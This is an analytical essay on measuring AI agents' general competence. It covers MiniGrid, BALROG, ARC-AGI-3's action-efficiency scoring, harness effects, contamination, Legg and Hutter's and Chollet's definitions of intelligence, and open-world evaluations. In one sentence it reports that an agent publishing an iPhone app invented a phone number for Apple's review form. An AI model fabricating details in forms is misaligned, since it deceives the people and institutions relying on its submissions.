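An untrained reinforcement-learning agent has to discover by trial and error that a key opens a door. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of keys and doors, and may include Farama's tutorial on this exact room. If the model solves the room in 19 actions on its first attempt, that shows it can use information from its training data, but not that it can learn something new.

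The harness can also make perception easier or harder. It might describe the view as "a key two steps ahead and one to the left", so the model doesn't have to identify or locate the key. Or it might send a picture or the 147 numbers of MiniGrid's default encoding, which the model has to interpret.

### BALROG

*BALROG* (2024), the source of the NetHack progress measure described earlier, tests language models on six games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which sets the suite as a student exercise, lists the games from easy to hard as BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. TextWorld consists of text adventures, and in Baba Is AI the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them.

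Each game has a progress score from 0 to 100. In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, an episode scores 100 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The other three games give partial credit, which in Crafter is the percentage of 22 achievements that the agent unlocks. An average score of 50 therefore means that the agent completed half of its BabyAI episodes, but in Crafter it can mean that the agent unlocked 11 achievements in every episode.

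Paglieri and colleagues tested models with text alone and with images added. The models did fairly well on the easier games. They were very far from solving NetHack, even though people have been writing guides to it for decades, so having read about a game is not enough to play it well.

Adding images lowered the scores further. The games were no harder, so the drop suggests that those models used images poorly. As with MiniGrid's pixel wrappers, a low score with images is weak evidence of poor planning.

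These results are two years old, and today's models are much stronger. BALROG also accepts outside submissions, and its toolkit supports several ways of prompting a model, so two leaderboard entries can differ in their prompts as well as models.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in 2019. That test and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of turn-based games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, 2026).

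The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a format in which the agent observes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A turn can return several grids in sequence to show an object moving. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. In a game with clicks, it has more than 4,000 possible actions each turn, most of which may do nothing.

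The designers made every game by hand and banned numbers, letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". MiniGrid's key-and-door room would break these rules because a key is a recognisable object. The designers also required each game to differ from the others, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

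Every game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers ran random agents to check that levels were hard to solve by chance. The agents were supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though tutorials could be easier. In the game ls20, a random agent wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

The suite has three sets of games:

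- The public set has 25 games that anyone can play.
- The semi-private set has 55 hidden games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models over the internet.
- The fully private set has another 55 hidden games, used for a competition in which the agents run offline.

The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones, which involve different mechanics. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, much as the fixed list of actions solves the key-and-door room.

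### Counting actions

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. For a level where the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*,

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 12 actions. A person who has never seen the game uses another 8 to find out how it works, so *h* is 20. An agent that explores for 18 actions and then plays the shortest solution takes 30, for a score of (20/30)², or 44%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%.

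Each exploratory action counts against an agent's score as much as any other action. Restarting a level does too, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Thinking, running code and simulating the game internally do not count. An agent that can write an accurate copy of the game and search it for a solution will therefore score much higher than one that tests its ideas in the real game.

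Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 44% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is (1 + 0.89 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 39%, even though the agent completed four of the five levels. An agent that completes all five with 1.6 times the human number of actions also scores 39%. MiniGrid's mean return is ambiguous in the same way, and reporting the share of levels completed and the number of actions separately resolves the ambiguity in both cases.

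A second limit caps the game score at the weighted share of completed levels, which is 10/15 in the example, so fast play on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%. With either maximum, an agent can get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level. If it finishes the first four levels in far fewer actions than people take, it can use a fifth more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%, or two thirds more if the maximum is 132%.

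The paper also illustrates the scoring with an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10, for a score of 1%. This case can't occur on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would still score 4%. The limit also prevents the agent from playing later levels, which have more weight, so the foundation's view that the limit has a negligible effect is true only of the level where the agent is stopped.

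### Which humans set the baseline

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. It dropped games that fell short of this. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. If the number of finishers is even, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results. If four of the ten people finish in 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, the baseline is 30.

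A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

The testers also had little reason to save actions, because they received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. They didn't know how they would be scored, and neither do the models, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But people who knew the scoring rule would probably set a tougher baseline.

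### One model with three harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On the easier public set, its score depended heavily on the harness.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

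OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning.

The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of the public game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it. OpenAI replaced this truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation.

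Together, the two changes nearly tripled the score and cut the model's text output to a sixth. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each change alone, so it's unclear which mattered more.

These results also cast doubt on an earlier explanation of why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored under 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and attributed the scores to three patterns of faulty reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But an agent that can't see its earlier reasoning will make many of the same mistakes as one that reasons badly, and a record of their moves may not be enough to tell the two apart.

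Schema, the third harness in the table, changes much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes how the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against everything it has observed, and plans inside it. This suits the scoring rule because planning inside a program uses no actions.

Part of Schema's score comes from second attempts. When Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with more reasoning and kept the higher score, whereas the human testers had one attempt. The reruns can't explain most of the difference between 38% and 95%, because an agent must still be able to play a game to score better on a second attempt.

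NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public set in August with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels. It used AVO, an agent system with a persistent memory and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. NVIDIA reports a baseline of 30% for the model without AVO, which was originally built to write faster code for graphics processors.

That origin makes it less likely that AVO's general design was tailored to ARC-AGI-3. But NVIDIA added tools for these games, and the games had been public since March. The result is good evidence that a capable model with a good memory system can master the public games, and weaker evidence that it can master unfamiliar ones.

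### GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden semi-private set with two harnesses, which its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Standard and Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI's July harness did. The table shows the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

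| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The best scores usually quoted, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium effort. More reasoning raises the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. It also lowers the total cost, because the agent needs fewer actions and so sends fewer requests.

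Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the adapter still gave 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. This is strange if the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning, because with no effort there should be little reasoning to preserve. The benefit may come largely from the fuller record of past moves, or from what the model writes in its replies. Running the adapter with only one of its two features would help settle the question.

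Constantin's headline goes too far, though. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was far better even without the adapter. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is misleading because only Astra had the adapter, and Constantin criticises this comparison too.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An agent can use more actions than the median tester on the other 4% and still score 99.9%, because efficient play on some levels can offset inefficient play on others in the same game.

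The table gives one score per setting and no confidence interval. Small differences, such as the one between 98.4% and 99.9%, could easily be due to chance. A hundred repeat runs, the number Jordan and colleagues recommend for bootstrap intervals, would cost about $2.6 million at maximum effort with the standard harness.

### Should every model get the same harness?

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues for testing every model with the same minimal harness. A harness built for these games includes its designers' ideas about how to play, so a high score partly measures the designers' intelligence. A person can walk into the testing centre and solve a game without such help, and the foundation expects a generally intelligent system could too. Using one harness also makes the models easier to compare.

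The ARC Prize Foundation supports this with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search its history of moves. They designed it around three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

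But the harness targeted three other games, so its success on TR87 is evidence that it carried over at least once. Later, in the competition on hidden games, ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke system. A harness made for ARC-AGI-3 can evidently work on new ARC-AGI-3 games, but these results don't show that it would help with anything else.

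The foundation takes the 97.1% in the Duke experiment as proof that perception isn't the problem, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the Duke harness let the model run code, which may have improved its perception as well as its memory. In a grid written as text, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart, so a model may miss a shape that a few lines of code could find.

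OpenAI objects that the minimal harness tests models in a way that nobody uses them. Its models learn during training to keep their private reasoning, and they keep it in products such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI argues that removing it understates what they can do.

This is a strong argument against equating the standard score with the model's ability. The foundation's main worry is about harnesses that contain human knowledge of the games, and neither retained reasoning nor compaction contains any. Both are general features, like a person's memory of what they were thinking a minute ago. The minimal harness also favours models that write good notes, so it isn't neutral.

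The argument for comparability is still sound. Each company's adapter is different, and outsiders can't see the preserved reasoning, so they can't tell from an adapter score whether one company has a better model or just a better memory system. Unequal tuning makes comparisons between learning algorithms ambiguous in the same way.

The standard score measures how efficiently a model learns a new game when it has to keep what it learns in its own notes. The adapter score measures the model together with its developer's memory system, which is closer to what a customer would use. A public-set score with a custom harness measures a whole engineered system on games that the system's designers could study.

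### The December standings

ARC Prize released its results for the year on December 4. The scores below are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This was the first perfect score by a model. NVIDIA had also reached 100% in August, but with a larger agent system.

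Gemini gains almost 48 points from its adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30. With adapters, both score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely separate them. The models' scores are still spread out under the standard harness, where Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads, but the ranking there may reflect note-taking as well as skill at the games.

Tufa Labs won the separately ranked offline competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, so its memory doesn't depend on the length of the conversation.

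Frieder's figure is the best of the team's submissions, so it may be slightly inflated by luck. Even so, both entries did better on their hidden games than the strongest commercial models, which scored under 1% in March with no special harness. The hidden sets differ, so the exact scores aren't comparable.

### Prior knowledge and contamination

Knowing a game in advance is especially valuable in ARC-AGI-3. In the level with a 12-action solution and a human baseline of 20, an agent that already knew the rules could skip the exploration and get the maximum score. From the score alone, we can't tell such an agent from one that learns extremely fast. If a model's training data contained the test games or very similar ones, a problem known as contamination, the model's score would overstate its ability to learn.

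ARC Prize found signs of this in its older tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. That doesn't prove the test puzzles were in its training data, since thousands of discussions and practice puzzles use the same colours.

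*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on hidden puzzles to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. Secrecy doesn't remove that risk, because a developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, the model will have trained on puzzles similar to nearly all of them. Similarly, agents in Procgen closed their generalisation gap once they had trained on enough levels.

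This is why the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones in kind as well as in detail. It also means nobody can measure contamination by comparing scores on the two sets. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But the semi-private games are harder by design, so the model might have scored lower on them even if it had never seen either set.

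Companies can still train on lookalike games, and outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Such training could explain part of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months. As evidence that its models can handle new games, OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But that game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original.

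Testing a commercial model also means sending the semi-private games to its developer's servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. The offline competition avoids this risk by running agents without internet access on fully private games. Leaks are therefore less likely to have affected Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% than any of the commercial scores, although Tufa Labs built its agent specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

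## From suite scores to general competence

Even if contamination played no part in GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the score alone wouldn't show that the model is generally competent. That conclusion needs three premises:

- The suite's tasks sample the abilities that make up general competence.
- An agent can succeed at the tasks only by using those abilities.
- An agent that uses the abilities in the suite will also use them in other settings.

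A suite can meet some of these conditions and not others. A set of hard mazes may require real planning but not test language. A memory task may test the right ability but reveal the answer. An agent may plan well on a grid of coloured cells but badly when shown the same map as a photograph.

### How designers choose the tasks

Designers choose a suite's tasks by judgement because nobody has a list of all possible tasks to sample from. Suite scores therefore can't be generalised in the way poll results can, where every voter had a known chance of being picked. ARC Prize lists four components of "agentic intelligence" that ARC-AGI-3 tests: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. The list omits working with other people, and the designers deliberately excluded language. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are deterministic and closed-ended,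 unlike the real world.

The foundation also looks for tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles of the first ARC test scored 97% and 98%. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding weaknesses, but it biases the sample. The first scores will understate an AI system's general competence, and later gains will overstate how much that competence has improved. According to Faisal, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. This rise shows how fast AI closed one gap that the designers had picked because it was wide.

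In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to treating benchmarks such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) and GLUE (language tasks) as measures of general progress. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. Every dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices, so they see using one to measure general progress as a failure of construct validity. They argue that adding tasks can't fix this, because no collection could represent everything, and recommend smaller claims about well-defined abilities.

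The objection applies at least as strongly to grid-worlds, whose tasks closely resemble one another. But it doesn't rule out a general measure in principle. If someone could define the whole set of tasks and the weight of each, researchers would at least know what a suite was sampling.

### All computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a set. It contains every environment that a computer program can generate, and an agent π gets the score

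Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of [ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π) ]

*V*(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so the same reward counts 128 times as much in the simpler one.

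*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some must count more than others, but this doesn't determine which ones. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people continue a pattern of shapes and the right answer follows the simplest rule that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

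No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity *K* of every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the universal intelligence measure is a theoretical definition that can't be applied directly to real agents.

A finite suite of hand-picked environments falls far short of estimating a general score that weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If the shortest program for the key-and-door room is 1,000 bits long, the room's weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and perfect returns in a hundred such rooms would add about 10⁻²⁹⁹ to the agent's score. The rest of the score depends on environments that nobody tested. Assuming that the agent does about as well in those as in the suite would presuppose the conclusion the suite was meant to support.

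Random sampling avoids this assumption. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* describes a test that would run an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results. If a tester drew 400 environments with probabilities proportional to their weights, the average return would estimate the measure (up to a constant factor) with a standard error of at most 0.025. But the tester would have to choose a programming language and a time limit, because some programs run forever.

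*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer for which the programs are written. On a machine with a one-word command for a key-and-door room, that room would have one of the largest weights in the score. The paper also points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less (about 12 characters of text) almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum and still lack what people mean by general competence, because it could fail in every environment as complicated as a MiniGrid room.

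### Counting what the agent already knew

Legg and Hutter's measure takes no account of how an agent came by its skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the first ARC test, objects that developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the averaging over tasks and training histories, the core of his formula is

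generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training doesn't supply. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the information in a full solution.

Suppose two agents reach the same level of skill in a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Agent A starts with almost no relevant knowledge (0.1) and learns a lot by playing (0.4), so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. Agent B has trained on thousands of similar games (0.8) and needs to learn very little (0.1), so it scores 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.56. ARC-AGI-3 would probably rank B higher, because B needs fewer actions.

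ARC Prize describes its benchmark as a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, but the action count covers only experience within the game. Instead of measuring priors, the designers try to make them equal by leaving cultural knowledge out of the games, which works only if no developer has trained a model on lookalike games. Measuring priors directly would be very hard because Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the lengths of shortest programs.

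Efficiency also depends on which resource the researcher counts. ARC Prize calculated that a human tester's brain uses about $0.00067 worth of electricity per game, assuming it runs on 20 watts. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. Astra beat the median tester on actions but cost about 500,000 times as much. The comparison favors people because it leaves out years of food and schooling and compares the cost of electricity with a commercial price. Still, ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes the phrase "as efficiently as a human", which has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the resource.

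### Why a failure can be more informative than a success

A task that requires an ability in people may not require it in machines. Legg and Hutter note that memory and arithmetic, which some intelligence tests include, were once considered hallmarks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer. Chess, too, turned out to be largely solvable by brute-force search.

This makes successes hard to interpret, but failures can still be informative. The table uses invented numbers for a researcher who initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have or lack some ability.

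| Test | Agents with the ability pass | Agents without it pass | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks with shortcuts | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The same tasks, with a harness that halves every pass rate | 47.5% | 30% | 61% | 43% |
| Hidden, unfamiliar tasks | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the first row, a pass barely changes the researcher's opinion, because many agents without the ability also pass, but a failure changes it a lot. This is the main defense of simple tests against Raji and colleagues' criticism. Success in a grid-world can't establish that an agent is generally competent, but repeatedly failing to fetch a visible key, given a fair chance, shows that it isn't.

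As the second row shows, a failure is weak evidence if the harness makes capable agents fail too. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 is an example, since OpenAI traced much of the model's confusion to the harness.

Hidden tasks make a pass more informative, as the last row shows, because they leave less room for memorising and overfitting. They don't exclude every shortcut, though, because if brute-force search can solve a game, it can still do so when the game is hidden.

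Researchers can also look at how an agent succeeded. When ARC Prize read Astra's working, it found that the model had written the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. This is much better evidence of modelling and planning than the score alone, and it makes luck or memorised moves an unlikely explanation.

The same finding impressed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for language models who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and says that nobody knows the answer. He doesn't accept the ARC-AGI result as proof of AGI, and he expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote this on the day of the announcement and called it very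 tentative.

### Whether grid-world scores predict anything else

Psychologists justify intelligence tests for people partly by what the scores predict. Legg and Hutter cite evidence that IQ predicts academic performance well. That relationship holds among people, who have similar brains and go to similar schools, but it may not hold among machines. With animals, it isn't clear what a test should predict. Legg and Hutter remark that if the standard were the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

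An obvious standard for an AI agent's general competence is useful work outside the suite. There is very little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether grid-world scores predict it. A good study would run many models with the same harness and compare their grid-world scores with their results on unrelated real tasks. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The December results that Faisal reports for ARC-AGI-3's standard harness cover three models, and two unrelated rankings of three models agree completely by chance one time in six.

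The study would also have to compare models released at about the same time, because newer models, like newer Atari algorithms, tend to do better on almost every test.

The available evidence consists mostly of individual cases. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, though, it scored below the estimate for the average human tester even with OpenAI's improved harness, so a poor harness can't fully explain its low scores. Because a model can solve a hard mathematical problem and still do poorly at small puzzle games, a low score is weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere.

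A high score can be just as misleading. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. The winning private score a year earlier, on different puzzles, was 24.03%. The open model that Frieder used has 176 billion parameters, about 2,300 times as many. A model with only 76 million parameters is very unlikely to write useful software or do research, whatever its score on grid puzzles.

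Frieder's results look more like evidence of transfer, because the same open model that did well on ARC-AGI-3 also scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, but it worked inside a different system for each test. The ARC-AGI-3 system is the note-keeping agent described earlier. In the ARC-AGI-2 system, independent agents write and test programs that solve a puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder credits the scores to many complementary choices rather than to any single component. The results therefore show that one model, with a lot of engineering, can do well on two related tests, but not that an agent built for one could do the other.

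Results outside games are uneven as well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent trials of agents on long, realistic tasks. The agents stayed coherent for long periods on well-organised coding projects but were brittle when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, where they could manage only tasks 10 to 100 times shorter than in text. Success in a grid game presented as text may therefore not carry over even to the same game on a screen.

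ARC Prize's organisers are more optimistic. In Faisal's account, they point to two mathematical results from 2026, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They say this work relies on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, which are acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. This is plausible as a description, but the relationship hasn't been measured, and GPT-5.6 Sol counts against it because it is strong at mathematics but plays poorly. The proofs also fit Marcus's prediction that Astra, like other recent models, would do best where answers can be verified.

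Castro's summary of algorithms that learn from scratch is discouraging. Reinforcement learning has a growing number of practical uses, but most if not all of them have required a team of experts. A good score on Atari doesn't mean that a company can apply the algorithm to its own problem. When such a project does succeed, it's hard to tell how much the experts contributed.

### Atari as a laboratory

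Castro proposes that researchers stop using old suites mainly to rank agents. If the only goal were to play Atari well, he writes, the Arcade Learning Environment might have outlived its usefulness. He would keep it to study why algorithms behave as they do. Other researchers have built versions that hide parts of the screen, supply a list of the objects on it, or replace the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movement. Because the underlying game stays the same, an experimenter can trace a change in performance to the modification.

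This use requires that findings about an algorithm hold elsewhere, but not that Atari be a fair sample of all tasks. Researchers can check findings one at a time, as Obando-Ceron and Castro did when they tested on Atari what they had discovered about optimisers on small tasks. Castro also disputes the claim that language models have made video games irrelevant to research. He points out that those models rest on decades of academic work done without chatbots in mind.

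### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues want to add a different kind of test, the *open-world evaluation*. An agent gets one long, messy task, preferably in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Afterwards, researchers read the record of the agent's actions instead of reducing it to a score.

In their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through the review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for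 the review form, which a benchmark that recorded only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed.

Such a test needs a much shorter inference than a grid-world does, because publishing an app is already a task that people care about. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Judging the results also takes experts and a lot of time, and human help can make an agent look more independent than it was. They therefore want open-world evaluations to supplement benchmarks.

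A game can count as an open-world evaluation too. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a language model plays one very long game while people follow its reasoning. Researchers could study a large grid-world the same way, by closely reading the agent's notes from a single long run.

### A test of invention

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it maintained that position after Astra's result. It is now building a harder benchmark and considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as using known ones.

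Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers could train for such a test, because any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Testing for invention is also difficult, because a task with a known answer shows at most that the agent rediscovered something. Mathematics offers one solution, since a computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before. But that would restrict the test to problems with verifiable answers, where Marcus expects today's models to do best.
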